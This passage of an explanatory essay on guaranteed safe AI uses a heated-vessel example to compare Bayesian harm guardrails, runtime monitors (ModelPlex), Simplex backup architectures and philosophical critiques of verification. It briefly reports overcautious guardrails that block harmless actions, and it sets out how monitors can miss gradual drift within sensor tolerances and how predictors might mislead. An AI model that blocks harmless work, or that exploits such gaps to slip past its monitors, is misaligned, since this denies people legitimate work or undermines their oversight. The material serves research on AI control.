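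Suppose the vessel's engineers assign probabilities to three theories: 0.90 to no reaction, 0.06 to a reaction that starts at 60 °C and 0.04 to one that starts at 70 °C. All their measurements come from 20 to 57 °C, where the theories make identical predictions, so more measurements in that range don't change the probabilities. With δ = 0.1, α has to be below 0.004 to cover every case, and all three theories remain on the list.

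For a start at 40 °C, every theory gives a harm probability of 0. At 65 °C, the second theory predicts certain harm, so the cautious estimate is 1, while the average over the theories is only 0.06. A guardrail that blocks actions with a harm probability above 0.1 would allow the vessel to start at 65 °C if it used the average, but not if it used the cautious estimate. The cautious estimate in effect shows where the evidence ends without a declared region, but only because someone thought of a reaction that starts at 60 °C.

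Bengio, Cohen and colleagues tested such guardrails in a simulation with ten possible actions, whose average rewards depend on ten unknown bits. A reward above a certain level causes an explosion and ends the run. With α close to 0, the guardrail blocked almost every action, so there were few explosions but little reward. With α close to 1, it blocked very little and explosions were frequent. At values in between, its results ranged from slightly better to slightly worse than those of a guardrail based on the average. Even a guardrail that used the true theory allowed many explosions when its limit was 10 per cent per action, because 25 actions at that level of risk have a 93 per cent chance of causing an explosion.

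### Later work on the Bayesian approach

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) proposes Scientist AI, a system that explains and predicts without pursuing goals of its own. Its Bayesian core keeps several competing theories and favours simple ones that fit the data, so its predictions are less likely to be overconfident.

In a follow-up paper, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) give a formal safety argument for the part that makes predictions. Their upper bound on the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor is the largest share of dangerous predictors among those with similar training losses, multiplied by the factor by which training could increase that share. They argue that both are small, because serious harm would take many coordinated errors and training does not reward the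 predictor for the consequences of its answers. A guardrail withholds an answer if the predicted odds of harm from giving it are too far above those from giving no answer.

This guarantee is relative to the ideal Bayesian posterior for the available data. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues exclude harm from honest mistakes due to a lack of data, and leave open whether the data are enough for the posterior to reflect the relevant hazards. If the data contain no evidence of the vessel's reaction, an honest predictor can estimate a low risk at 65 °C and still satisfy the theorem. The 2026 result therefore addresses a predictor that misleads people, while the 2024 bound was on the true probability of harm.

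*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) uses unfamiliarity as a warning. Its agent receives rewards between 0 and 1 but treats a reward of −L as possible, where L is large. After a long run of good rewards, trying something new could increase the agent's rewards only slightly but could reduce them greatly. When its expected value drops to −1 or below, a trusted mentor takes over. For example, if L is 99 and the agent otherwise expects the full reward of 1, a 2 per cent chance of being stuck at −99 lowers the expected value to −1.

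Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent's own decisions will not be the first to cause any sufficiently simple kind of event. Only a mentor can cause such an event for the first time. "The temperature passes 60 °C" has a very short description, so the theorem suggests that the agent would avoid this event even if nobody declared a region, although the guarantee depends on the size of L. The proof again assumes that the true environment has a positive prior, and no computer can run the agent exactly.

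### Bounds too loose to use

An engineer who states uncertainty honestly may get a bound of 100 per cent for everything the system is meant to do. Part of this looseness comes from the calculation, because robust Markov decision processes usually allow a different worst case at every step, even when the unknown quantity never changes. Suppose a vent near the vessel is stuck either open or shut, and nobody knows which. Strong draughts occur in 90 per cent of steps if it is open and 10 per cent if it is shut. The chance of a strong draught followed by a calm step is 9 per cent in both cases. A verifier that lets the vent be open in the first step and shut in the second calculates 81 per cent for the same sequence.

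Better calculations can remove some of this looseness, but the rest reflects real ignorance. Dalrymple and colleagues consider that an advantage, because the strength of a guarantee then depends on how reliable the model is. A loose bound can also show which measurement to make next. In the example with three theories, one careful laboratory test at 65 °C would settle whether the reaction starts at 60 °C.

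This reply is weaker for systems that can't wait for more tests. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues list overcaution as an open problem because some simple theories may fit any amount of data and still predict harm from harmless actions. They suggest that a mentor could give the system evidence against such theories by demonstrating safe behaviour.

### When the true theory is not on the list

Gelb (2025), in *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, shows how a Bayesian learner can keep making bad predictions. The learner assumes that a coin has a fixed, unknown bias, but the coin shows one head, then two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on. At the end of each long run, the learner gives a probability of about two thirds to the side it has just been seeing, and that side then never appears in the next run, which is twice as long. More data never fix this, because every hypothesis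 the learner considers wrongly assumes a fixed bias.

For independent data, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues note that the posterior concentrates on the theories closest to the truth on the distribution that produced the data. If the vessel's engineers had listed only theories without a reaction, one of them could match the measurements up to 57 °C perfectly, and the harm estimate at 65 °C would be 0.

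The engineers could avoid this error by adding a partial hypothesis to their list, such as "the model holds up to 60 °C, and above that anything may happen". The cautious estimate at 65 °C would then go back to 1. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues also hope for bounds based on partial explanations, which might remove the need for one complete and correct theory. But the engineers still have to choose the 60 °C limit, just as they did when they declared a region.

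### The credal set is an assumption too

A credal set can be wrong in the same way as a single prediction. The bound of 0.6 per cent for a vessel at 62 °C relied on the belief that cooling usually works above 60 °C. In the real vessel, cooling never works above that temperature, and harm is certain. The weaker belief, that the temperature changes by at most 5 degrees a step, is true, but it rules out harm for only five steps. Every distribution the engineers exclude tightens the bound and adds a claim about the world that could be false.

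Dalrymple and colleagues respond to this kind of objection by arguing that any strategy for building safe AI depends on beliefs about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. How much this helps depends on whether people can read the model. A credal set that varies with the state takes much longer to write down than "20 ≤ x ≤ 60". If a neural network computes the set from hundreds of variables, a chemist may have no practical way to find the temperature at which the set is too narrow.

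## Third view: check the model during operation and keep a backup controller

The first two views rely on what engineers know before a system starts running. On the third view, only measurements taken during operation can show whether a model holds, so every safety proof should come with a runtime monitor, a program that compares measurements with the model's predictions. If the measurements and predictions disagree, a backup controller takes over and brings the system to a safe state.

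Platzer distinguishes building a model correctly from building the right model. KeYmaera X can establish the first by proving that the controller is safe in the model. But Platzer points out that renaming a verified bouncing-ball file "car" and proving it again would not make any actual car safer.

The simplest monitor, which watches for harm itself, can be enough for ordinary software, because a program can stop when a condition fails and let other code handle the problem. Mitsch and Platzer argue that it can't work for physical systems, because physical events can't be undone. For the vessel, an alarm at 90 °C would come too late. Similarly, if a car must stay at least a foot away from other cars, its monitor has to check the stopping distance at the current speed, while there is still room to brake.

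### Deriving the monitor from the proof

ModelPlex, a method that Mitsch and Platzer developed for KeYmaera X, derives a monitor from a verified model.

This approach starts with a proof, completed before operation, that all runs of the model are safe. Let α be one time step, in which the controller chooses an action and the physical system responds. The engineers find an invariant J, a condition that is true in every starting state and false in every unsafe state. They then prove J → [α]J, which means that if J is true before a run of α, it is true afterward. In the vessel's original certificate, J was "the temperature is below 90 °C".

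For each pair of successive measurements, x and x⁺, the monitor then checks whether some run of the model leads from x to x⁺, or ⟨α⟩(x = x⁺) in symbols. One such run is enough for the measurements to fit the model, whereas safety must hold for all runs.

A computer can't search through all possible runs while the plant is operating. ModelPlex therefore converts the condition into arithmetic, and proves that any measurements that satisfy the arithmetic also satisfy the original condition. With c(x) for the controller's action at temperature x, the conversion for the vessel goes like this:

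1. ⟨u := c(x); w := \*; ?(−1 ≤ w ≤ 1); x := x + u + w⟩ (x = x⁺). Some run of the model ends at the new measurement. The question mark discards runs in which the disturbance w is out of range.
2. ∃w (−1 ≤ w ≤ 1 ∧ x⁺ = x + c(x) + w). Some allowed disturbance explains the change.
3. x + c(x) − 1 ≤ x⁺ ≤ x + c(x) + 1. The new temperature is within 1 degree of the expected one.

The last line contains only measurements and the controller's known action, so a program can evaluate it almost instantly.

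Suppose someone fills the vessel with liquid at 61 °C. The controller cools by 2 degrees and draughts can change the temperature by up to 1 degree either way, so the monitor accepts a next temperature of 58 to 60 °C. But the reaction adds 4 degrees, so the thermometer shows 62 to 64 °C. The monitor raises an alarm after one step, although its formula contains neither the reaction nor the 60 °C limit. A backup cooler that removes 8 degrees a step then lowers the temperature by 3 to 5 degrees a step, despite the reaction and the draughts, and brings it below 60 °C after two steps.

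The monitor also catches the thermometer that reads 5 degrees low, which defeated every proof about the declared region. When the thermometer reads 58 °C, the liquid is really at 63 °C. The controller cools, but the liquid still warms to between 64 and 66 °C, so the next reading is 59 to 61 °C. The monitor rejects that reading because it accepts only 55 to 57 °C. A constant error shifts every reading by the same amount, so the readings still show the temperature rising.

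### What a passed check implies

If the previous temperature was in J and the new one passes the check, the step matches a run of α. Because J → [α]J has been proved, the new temperature is also in J. By repeating this argument from the start, the engineers know that the real vessel has been safe up to the latest measurement. It will remain safe as long as its behaviour fits the model.

A step can pass the check even if the model's explanation for it is wrong. If an open window removed an extra 4 degrees at 61 °C, it would cancel the effect of the reaction, and the vessel would move to between 58 and 60 °C. The check would pass and the vessel would be safe at that moment, but the engineers would have learned nothing about the reaction.

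An alarm doesn't prove that there is danger. Platzer's model of a bouncing ball assumes that the ball loses no speed when it hits the ground. With x for height, v for velocity and g for the acceleration due to gravity, one condition in its monitor is 2g(x⁺ − x) = v² − (v⁺)². Any real ball loses speed when it bounces, so it fails the check. But losing speed only makes the ball bounce lower, so the safety claim, that it never rises above its starting height, is still true. The alarm means that the proof of that claim no longer applies.

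A monitor based on a very precise model can therefore raise many unnecessary alarms. For systems with complicated physics, Mitsch and Platzer reduce this problem by having the monitor check only the facts about the motion that the safety proof used. The real system may then depart from the predicted path as long as those facts remain true.

The finished formula cannot yet run as a program because it uses real numbers with unlimited precision. VeriPhy, a tool Platzer describes, turns such formulas into machine code through a chain of computer-checked proofs.

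### Recovery after an alarm

Mitsch and Platzer prove one theorem about bad control choices and another about wrong models. The first offers much more protection.

Suppose a neural network controls the vessel and proposes heating at 58 °C. The monitor finds that the verified model does not allow this action and blocks it before it reaches the heater. The backup controller then supplies an allowed action. The safety proof already covered that action, so by the first theorem, every state it can lead to under the modelled physics is in J.

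With a monitor and a backup controller, engineers can use controllers that are too large to verify directly. Platzer estimates that writing out every decision of the collision avoidance system ACAS X would have produced a model with about half a trillion cases. A monitor only has to check the action the controller has just chosen.

The second theorem concerns a measurement that fails the model's check after an earlier one passed. If the backup had taken over at the time of the earlier measurement, every state that the modelled physics could have led to would be in J. But the engineers learn of the problem only from the later measurement, after the physical effect has occurred.

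The theorem's conclusion is about the modelled physics, and the failed check has just shown that the real physics is different. The theorem also requires the backup to choose an action that the verified model allows. For the vessel at 61 °C, that model allows only cooling by 2 degrees, after which it predicts 58 to 60 °C, but the real vessel would still warm up. The stronger cooler can keep the vessel safe, but to prove this, the engineers need information that isn't in the original model.

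### Noisy sensors and imprecise actuators

The 2018 paper by Mitsch and Platzer extends ModelPlex to systems whose state can't be measured exactly. For an imprecise actuator, the monitor checks whether some effect within the stated tolerance could have produced the result. For example, if a cooler set to lower the temperature by 2 degrees may lower it by anywhere from 1.5 to 2.5, the monitor accepts a correspondingly wider range of temperatures.

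If the sensor is noisy, the monitor accepts two consecutive readings when the model allows some pair of true values within the sensor's error of them. With a thermometer accurate to within 0.5 °C, the monitor accepts any reading from 57 to 61 °C after a reading of 61 °C. A vessel whose true temperature is 61 °C warms to at least 62 °C, so the next reading is at least 61.5 °C and the alarm still goes off. If the thermometer is accurate only to within 1 °C, the monitor has to accept readings up to 62 °C. The thermometer might then show 61 °C when the liquid has reached 62 °C, and the monitor would miss the first step of the runaway.

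Safety also requires a more cautious controller. The controller's proof must show that every true temperature compatible with the reading stays in J, whereas the monitor only has to find one that explains the readings. The theorem assumes that the sensor's error never exceeds the stated tolerance, so it does not cover the thermometer that reads 5 degrees low, even though the monitor happens to detect that fault.

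Small deviations can add up over many checks without failing any of them. In one of Mitsch and Platzer's examples, an aircraft measures the constant speed of another aircraft to within 0.1 units, so two correct readings can differ by up to 0.2. Readings of 0.5, 0.65 and 0.8 pass if the monitor compares only neighbouring pairs, although no constant speed could produce all three, since the first and last differ by 0.3. With an error tolerance of Δ, the true value can drift from the model's prediction by up to 2Δ(n + 1) over n steps without an alarm.

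A monitor can detect this drift by keeping a range of possible true values. After the first reading, the speed must be between 0.4 and 0.6. The second reading narrows this to between 0.55 and 0.6. The third reading puts the speed between 0.7 and 0.9, which doesn't overlap with the remaining range, so the monitor raises an alarm. The monitor only needs to store the current range, not the full history of readings.

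Mitsch and Platzer tested monitors in simulations with random disturbances. With perfect sensors, the monitors classified every step correctly. For a water tank with noisy sensors, about 6 per cent of the steps the monitors passed should have raised an alarm, and the monitors raised false alarms on about 7 per cent of the correct steps.

### Simplex architectures

Pairing a powerful controller with a simpler backup is an older idea than ModelPlex. In the Simplex architecture, from the 1990s, an unverified "advanced" controller normally runs the system. A decision module switches to a "baseline" controller if the advanced one could soon cause a safety violation. Engineers must verify the baseline controller and the decision module in advance, which is difficult for systems with complicated physics.

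Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, remove the need to verify the baseline controller. At every time step:

1. The advanced controller proposes a command.
2. The baseline controller adds further commands that should keep the system safe indefinitely. For a car, they might be to steer to the side of the road and stop.
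3. The decision module calculates whether the whole sequence is safe for every disturbance that the model allows. If it is, the module stores the sequence and carries out its first command.
4. If the sequence is unsafe, or the calculation takes too long, the module carries out the next command from the last sequence it accepted.

The safety proof is a simple induction. The system starts with a safe sequence of commands, and the decision module replaces it only with another safe one, so a safe sequence is always available, whatever the two controllers propose. A module that rejected every proposal would also be safe, so Mehmood and colleagues prove a second theorem. It shows that the advanced controller always stays in charge if it never proposes a command from which recovery is impossible and if the backup controller and decision module perform optimally.

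In tests on simulated F-16 aircraft, the architecture used neural networks trained to avoid collisions between two aircraft. When the networks alone controlled three aircraft, two came within 175 feet of each other. The architecture kept all three at least 1,602 feet apart, above the required 1,500 feet. With fifteen aircraft, the smallest distance was 1,500.5 feet.

ARIA's original programme thesis cites the black-box version as a way to certify an AI system whose main controller is hard to verify. Before each action, a fast verifier would have to confirm that a backup controller could very likely still return the system to safety afterwards.

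However, the decision module calculates with a model that Mehmood and colleagues assume is accurate. They don't consider this assumption too demanding because conventional control theory makes it too. The architecture protects the vessel from a bad controller, but not from the reaction that the vessel engineers' equation omits. At 61 °C, a decision module using that equation would accept "cool by 2 degrees from now on" as permanently safe.

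Engineers can reduce this weakness by treating modelling errors as disturbances. In a simulation of seven robots, Mehmood and colleagues allowed for small errors in every position and velocity at each step, and the safety calculation took about 2 milliseconds. They still had to choose the maximum error beforehand.

### Several candidate models

If a monitor rejects a model, the system needs another one to act on. *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (Fulton and Platzer, 2019) starts with several candidate models, each with its own controller, safety proof and monitors. The system takes only actions that are safe according to every remaining model. When a measurement contradicts a model, the system discards it, which may allow more actions.

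Fulton and Platzer produce the candidates with what they call verification-preserving model updates. Each update changes the model's equations or its controller and adapts the safety proof at the same time, so engineers can prepare for likely errors in a model without starting each proof from scratch.

Suppose the vessel's engineers have two candidate models. In the first, a reaction starts above 52 °C, and cooling by 2 degrees a step can't then stop the temperature from rising. In the second, there is no reaction. The controller may therefore heat only up to 50 °C, which keeps the vessel at or below 52 °C. Both models make the same predictions in that range, so the system could run for years without producing data that shows which one is right.

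One version of Fulton and Platzer's algorithm prioritizes actions that could rule out a candidate model. Such an experiment is safe for the vessel because the strong backup cooler can lower the temperature whether or not there is a reaction. If the controller heats at 53 °C, the candidate without a reaction predicts 53 to 55 °C and the other predicts 57 to 59 °C, so a single measurement will rule out at least one.

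The approach requires at least one candidate to be correct. If measurements contradict every candidate, none remain, so any action is vacuously "safe according to every remaining candidate". Engineers would have to add a rule that hands control to the backup when no candidates remain.

### Assumptions that sensors can check

Engineers can also start with the system and work out what it needs from its environment. *Introspective Environment Modeling* (Seshia, 2019) proposes having an algorithm analyse the system and derive assumptions about its environment. These assumptions must guarantee that the system operates correctly when they hold, and sensors must be able to check them efficiently. The approach is meant for environments so complex that designers can't predict which objects and agents the system will meet.

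*Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (2016) recommends the weakest sufficient assumptions, but accepts stronger ones if they are easier for people to understand or for a program to monitor. For the vessel, the weakest assumption that guarantees a temperature below 90 °C is that nothing in the surroundings ever causes it to reach 90 °C. A monitor could detect a violation of this assumption only after the harm had happened, so a stronger assumption that can be checked earlier is necessary.

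A more useful assumption is that the temperature rises by at most 2 degrees in a heating step and doesn't rise in a cooling step. Under this assumption, a vessel that starts at or below 57 °C never exceeds 57 °C. Thermometer readings are enough to check both conditions, and the reaction violates the second as soon as it raises the temperature during a cooling step. If a cold draught suddenly lowers the temperature by 5 degrees, the assumption still holds, but the ModelPlex monitor for the full model would raise an alarm.

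So far, researchers have derived such assumptions automatically only in fairly simple cases. Seshia's paper solves a simplified version of the problem for planning tasks whose goals are written in temporal logic, a language for describing sequences of events.

*Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) applies a similar idea to systems in which a neural network interprets sensor data. The method first checks that the rest of the system would be safe if the network always interpreted the data correctly. It then calculates the weakest assumption about the network's outputs under which the system remains safe. Proving that the network always satisfies this assumption is infeasible, partly because nobody has a good mathematical model of the sensor and the random conditions around it. A monitor therefore checks the outputs against the assumption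 during operation. Developers can also use the assumption to train and test the network.

The monitor can contain mistakes too. Sokolsky, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Monitoring Assumptions in Assume-Guarantee Contracts*, point out that a program usually receives its inputs through a software library that may change their format. If the library for the vessel's thermometer reports tenths of a degree and the monitor is written for whole degrees, an ordinary change of 1 degree registers as a jump of 10 degrees. Sokolsky and colleagues therefore add a second verification step before deployment, to establish that an alarm corresponds to an actual violation of the assumption.

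### A separate model for the backup

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest disabling an AI system when there are signs that its world model is inaccurate. But disabling the controller of a moving car would be dangerous, so they call for a trustworthy backup that can bring the system to a safe state. They also suggest deploying some systems for a limited period. At the end of that period, the system shuts down or switches to a safe mode unless the verifier has approved it again. A shorter period makes verification easier because the proof has to cover less time.

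In their driving example, the main system has a detailed specification, with rules for lawful and appropriate driving, and a world model that covers other road users, the road layout, the weather and the time of day. Monitors check whether the car is still in the conditions it was designed for. If it isn't, the backup takes over. The backup has a smaller specification and its own world model, which makes weaker assumptions about the surroundings. For example, the main model might assume clear lane markings, while the model for an emergency stop assumes only that the brakes work and the road surface provides a certain amount of grip. There may be several levels of backup.

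The vessel's backup could use a model like this:

| | Main model | Backup's model |
|---|---|---|
| Validity region | 20 to 60 °C | Any temperature up to 80 °C |
| Change per step apart from the controller's action | −1 to +1 degree | −1 to +7 degrees |
| Specification | Stay between 20 and 60 °C | Stay below 90 °C |
| Cooling per step | 2 degrees | 8 degrees |

Suppose the vessel starts between 20 and 57 °C, with an accurate thermometer. As long as every step passes the main model's check, the temperature stays in that range. In the worst case, the first step that fails starts just below 55 °C, and the controller adds 1 degree while the surroundings add 7, which leaves the vessel below 63 °C. From there, the backup lowers the temperature by at least 1 degree a step, so the vessel never reaches 90 °C.

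This argument uses the main model only for steps that the monitor has already checked, so it doesn't assume that the model is right. Suppose the reaction starts at 52 °C, which makes the declared region wrong. When the controller heats at 54 °C, the temperature rises to between 58 and 60 °C. The monitor accepts only 54 to 56 °C, so the backup takes over and the vessel stays safe.

The guarantee now depends on the backup's model, the thermometer, the monitor and the cooler. A limit of 7 degrees a step is a much weaker claim than a limit of 1 degree, so it can hold even if there are reactions that nobody has identified. But a reaction that added 10 degrees a step would overpower the cooler. To rule that out, the engineers need evidence about temperatures at which they never intended to run the vessel.

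## Fourth view: no formal statement can certify that a model fits the world

The backup keeps the vessel safe only if the surroundings never warm it by more than 7 degrees a step, and no proof can establish that they will stay within that limit. On the fourth view, every safety proof depends on an unprovable assumption like this one. A proof only relates formal descriptions to one another, so a formal statement of where a model is valid can't certify that the model fits the world there. Critics of program verification made this argument decades before anyone proposed guaranteed safe AI.

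### Smith on models and the world

On 5 October 1960, an American early-warning station in Greenland reported a large Soviet missile attack. The moon had risen and was reflecting the station's radar signals. The people who assessed the report doubted it, partly because the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York. In *The Limits of Correctness*, Smith (1985) sees no reason to think that a proof of the system's correctness would have prevented the false alarm. The proof would have relied on the same model as the program, and the designers had left the moon out of that model.

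Models have to leave things out to be usable. A model for drug dosing may include a patient's weight and ignore their taste in music, but a machine that injects the drug acts on the whole patient. Logicians have a precise theory, called model theory, of how descriptions and programs relate to a model. In 1985 they had no theory of how a model relates to the world, and Smith doubted that researchers would agree on what such a theory should look like.

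A proof of correctness therefore shows only that a program and a specification agree. Suppose the specification is that a program must return two numbers whose product is C. A program that always returns 1 and C meets this specification, but a user who enters 14 probably wants 2 and 7. Smith suggests replacing the word "correctness" with "relative consistency". In a later column quoted by the blogger egdaylight, the software-safety researcher Nancy Leveson likewise writes that formal verification "can show only the consistency of two formal models".

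Simulation can't certify that a model fits the world, because a simulation is also built on a model. Only use in the real setting tests the model itself. For some systems, such as a missile defence, nobody wants that test because it would require a real attack.

### Fetzer and applied mathematics

The philosopher James Fetzer makes a broader claim in *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988). He argues that deduction can establish the properties of an algorithm, because an algorithm is a logical structure, but that a program running on a computer is a physical cause, whose effects people can learn only from experience. He concludes that a completely reliable method for guaranteeing a program's performance is "not even a theoretical possibility".

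Ladkin (2019), in *Fetzer*, offers a short refutation. If a specification is logically equivalent to "true", anyone can prove in one step that a real program satisfies it. The logic is sound, but the result is again vacuously true. Every program satisfies such a specification, so the proof gives the vessel's engineers no information about their vessel.

In *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness*, the logician Jon Barwise answers more usefully that Fetzer's limits apply to all applied mathematics. A theorem about a model is informative about the world to the extent that the model fits it, and usually nobody can prove that it does. People still have good reason to trust many models, because evidence can justify a belief without proving it. Models of computers are among the better ones because people designed the machines. Barwise is much less confident about models of a computer's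 surroundings and users, which have to cover things like what a user believes about the program. That doubt applies to world models for AI systems, which mostly describe surroundings and users.

Paulson (2025), in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, thinks that Fetzer's argument works only against someone who wants verification to replace testing entirely. The developers of seL4, a fully verified operating system kernel, still run tests, including tests of code that the proof assumes to be correct and of whether the kernel's interface is the one they intended. But Paulson also quotes the physicist Eugene Wigner, who said that every empirical law has the "disquieting quality that one does not know its limitations". This is more awkward for validity statements, because a validity region is a claim to know those limitations.

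### Models of open systems

Governments use computer models of groundwater and rock chemistry for purposes such as judging whether a site is safe for nuclear waste. In *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences* (1994), Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz argue that nobody can verify such models, because verification is possible only in a closed system, where every component is established independently.

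They illustrate this with the sentence "If it rains tomorrow, I will stay home and revise this paper." It rains, but the writer goes out because of a death in the family. The sentence was an honest statement of intent, but it left out the condition that nothing else would intervene. Models of natural systems have many such conditions. Their inputs come from incomplete measurements that depend on assumptions about the instruments, and the models average over details smaller than their grid.

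A model can agree well with data and still be wrong, because different models can imply the same measurements and two errors in one model can cancel. Oreskes and colleagues cite a review of five studies that compared models' forecasts with what happened later. None of the forecasts was accurate, typically because the modellers had misunderstood the system or had not anticipated a change in it.

The hydrologist C. F. Tsang had proposed something close to a validity region, in which a model is validated only for a particular process, site or range of applicability. Oreskes and colleagues reply in a note that even within such a range, more than one model will fit the data. They add that the range depends on how accurate the model has to be, and ask who decides what is acceptable. The second point is right, but it is a reason to publish the error bound with the region. The first is harder to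 answer, as the vessel example shows.

### An impurity in the vessel

Suppose a new batch of liquid contains an impurity that makes the reaction start at 50 °C instead of 60 °C. The model's only state variable is temperature, and the validity region D is a condition on temperature. At 55 °C the vessel is well inside D, but the model's prediction is wrong by 4 degrees a step. The controller heats the vessel past 50 °C as usual. From then on, the temperature rises by 4 to 6 degrees in a heating step and by 1 to 3 degrees even in a cooling step, until it reaches 90 °C.

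Every formal check passes, just as it would if the region were too wide. The theorem is unchanged, and Lean still accepts the proof of `Safe`. But the theorem guarantees safety only if `Accurate` holds, and `Accurate` is false for this batch. The theorem is therefore vacuously true, even though the vessel is about to explode.

A validity region can exclude only conditions that somebody has thought of. Sceptics go further and conclude that engineers can write the region only in the model's own variables, so it can't exclude anything the model leaves out. Taken literally, that is too strong, because engineers can add a condition on something outside the model, such as "the liquid is at least 99 per cent pure". But they will do this only if they suspect that purity matters, and the list of possible conditions is endless. Smith imagines a contract for a refrigerator that keeps its contents between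 3 and 6 °C. A customer could put a running toaster inside, turn the refrigerator upside down, spin it at 10,000 revolutions per minute or take it into space. Contracts between people work because common sense covers the conditions that nobody wrote down, but a verifier has only the written ones.

The engineers could add the condition "and nothing else affects the temperature". No program could check that condition, but the error bound already implies something similar. The bound is that inside D, the next temperature is within 1 degree of x + u, whatever the cause. It therefore covers contaminated batches without mentioning them, and the impurity makes it false.

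A runtime monitor can expose a false claim about temperature after a single heating step, just as it would for a reaction that starts at 52 °C. The region couldn't exclude the contaminated batch, but the error bound lets people discover that something is wrong if the omitted factor affects a quantity they measure and leaves them time to react.

### The regress

The engineers might add a second statement about where the first one holds. Suppose trial log 17, the evidence listed in the Lean version, covers forty batches from one supplier. The second statement could be "the validity statement holds for all batches from this supplier". But the forty batches support it only if the supplier keeps using the same process and raw materials. A third statement could include that condition, but it would need its own evidence.

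In Lean, each new statement would become another condition of `Safe`. The theorem would get longer, but no program could ever establish its last condition. Testing more batches doesn't end the regress either, because a model that fits every batch tested so far may not fit the next one. Paulson gives the example of Bertrand Russell's chicken, which the farmer feeds every day until he kills it.

All beliefs about the world face this regress, so it isn't by itself a reason to distrust validity statements in particular, though it does rule out a final certificate. Engineers have some choice about where to stop, and they can stop at a much weaker claim than the one they started with. For example, with the impurity, the surroundings add 3 to 5 degrees per step, so the main model's limit of 1 degree is false, but the backup model's limit of 7 degrees still holds.

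### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, directs these arguments at the proposals by Dalrymple and colleagues and at related work by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro. Engineers formally checked the software of the Perseverance Mars lander for internal faults, but nobody proved that it would land safely. Dickson expects guarantees for AI to be similarly limited, covering at best rough approximations of a system's behaviour over short periods. Ammann (2025), in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, accepts that the guarantees are about a model and that no model is perfect, but disputes how much follows from this.

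Part of the disagreement is about whether the proposals promise a failure rate of 0 per cent, as Dickson reads them. Martinez Suñe replies that the specification itself may allow some probability of harm, and Ammann gives the example of a proof that a temperature has at most a 1 per cent chance of exceeding 15 °C. These replies correct Dickson's misreading but don't answer the omitted-variable argument, because a bound of 1 per cent is also calculated in a model and would be as wrong for the contaminated batch as a bound of 0.

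Dickson also objects that precise predictions need impossibly detailed data. Mapping one-millionth of a human brain took researchers at Google years and produced 1.4 petabytes of data. Ammann answers that a guarantee needs an accurate model, not an exact one. For example, "The temperature will be below 50" can be true without giving the exact temperature. Ammann is right about this. The vessel proof covers every starting temperature from 20 to 57 °C, so nobody has to measure the starting temperature precisely. However, the reply applies only to quantities that the model includes.

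In the same exchange about viruses, Dickson says that the only way to predict precisely how a new virus affects people is to simulate a whole human body for years, and that in 2022 a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. Ammann proposes an overapproximation. A program would model each pairing of a viral protein with a protein on the surface of a human cell, to check whether any could help the virus enter. If none could, the virus wouldn't be able to infect anyone. The check would also reject some useful gene therapies, because it errs on the side of caution.

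This is far less work than simulating a body, but it covers only one route to harm. Dickson mentions another, using the gene-editing tool CRISPR to insert a harmful sequence directly into a cell's DNA. There may be routes that biologists don't know about. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds mentions the recent discovery of RNA in the gut that assembles itself into rectangles and has no known function.

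In a comment under Ammann's post, Omohundro, a co-author of the paper by Dalrymple and colleagues, suggests a way to avoid modelling the biology. A biosafety board would list permitted DNA sequences, and the proof would establish only that a synthesis machine makes nothing else. The proof would then need a model of the machine but not of the human body. The board would judge whether the listed sequences are harmless, and no verifier would check that judgement.

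In an online discussion of the paper by Dalrymple and colleagues, a critic argues that even a few safety variables can depend on almost anything in the world, so predicting them is as hard as predicting everything. A defender answers that engineers can prove that a bridge withstands an earthquake of a given strength without modelling the Earth's climate. Both can be right about different systems. Bridge engineers know from long experience which influences they can ignore, but the makers of a new chemical, or of an AI system that deals with millions of people, have much less of that experience.

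Dickson also asks how anyone can know that the machine in front of them is the one the proof describes. Ammann suggests combining cryptographic authentication with hardware that people can trust hasn't been tampered with. That could tie a certificate to the vessel's controller, but not to the liquid someone pours into the vessel.

Dickson and Ammann also disagree about how much AI will help. Dickson grants that AI will make proofs easier to find, but expects no major help with models until AI is superintelligent, which would be too late. Ammann expects AI assistants to help with models much sooner. Such an assistant might well have found a report of the impurity in the chemical literature. Better tools make omissions rarer, but they can't show that none are left.

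### Certainty and usefulness

Dalrymple and colleagues' general reply is that every safety method rests on assumptions, and this is true of testing too. A thousand test runs with pure batches would have missed the impurity, just as the proof did, so the omitted-variable argument is not a reason to prefer testing alone.

They also claim that a world model at least makes the assumptions explicit, but this is only partly right. The vessel's validity statement specifies that the model's error is at most 1 degree, but not that this limit depends on the purity of the liquid, because nobody knew that it did. Still, a chemist who reads the statement can see which experiment would refute it, whereas a controller trained on temperature logs comes with no such statement.

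The stronger objection, that validity statements are useless, therefore fails, and the sceptics' own work gives it little support. Smith considers correctness proofs very useful because trying to write one forces people to set out their model, which often exposes errors. Oreskes and colleagues think confirmation comes in degrees and grows with the number and variety of observations. Where public safety is at stake, they want modellers to show how well a model corresponds to the world and "to delineate the limits of that correspondence". A validity statement is one way to do this. Even Dickson expects proofs about approximate models to make cars and drones safer.

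Paulson (2025) argues in *Program verification is not all-or-nothing* that verification can teach people something before it is complete. Bridges are a good example of useful partial knowledge, because engineers made them much safer without proving that their theory fitted each riverbed. Dalrymple and colleagues report that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and that a better theoretical understanding later cut the rate to below 0.4 per cent per decade.

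The weaker objection, that certainty about the world is unavailable, still stands, and Ammann doesn't contest it. The remaining dispute is whether good enough models exist where people most need guarantees. In a comment under Ammann's post, Hatfield-Dodds complains that advocates cite well-understood, closed domains to argue that the approach is feasible, but advanced AI in general to argue that it is necessary. He also calls runtime monitoring an excellent idea, but says it would be pointless if anyone really had a guarantee.

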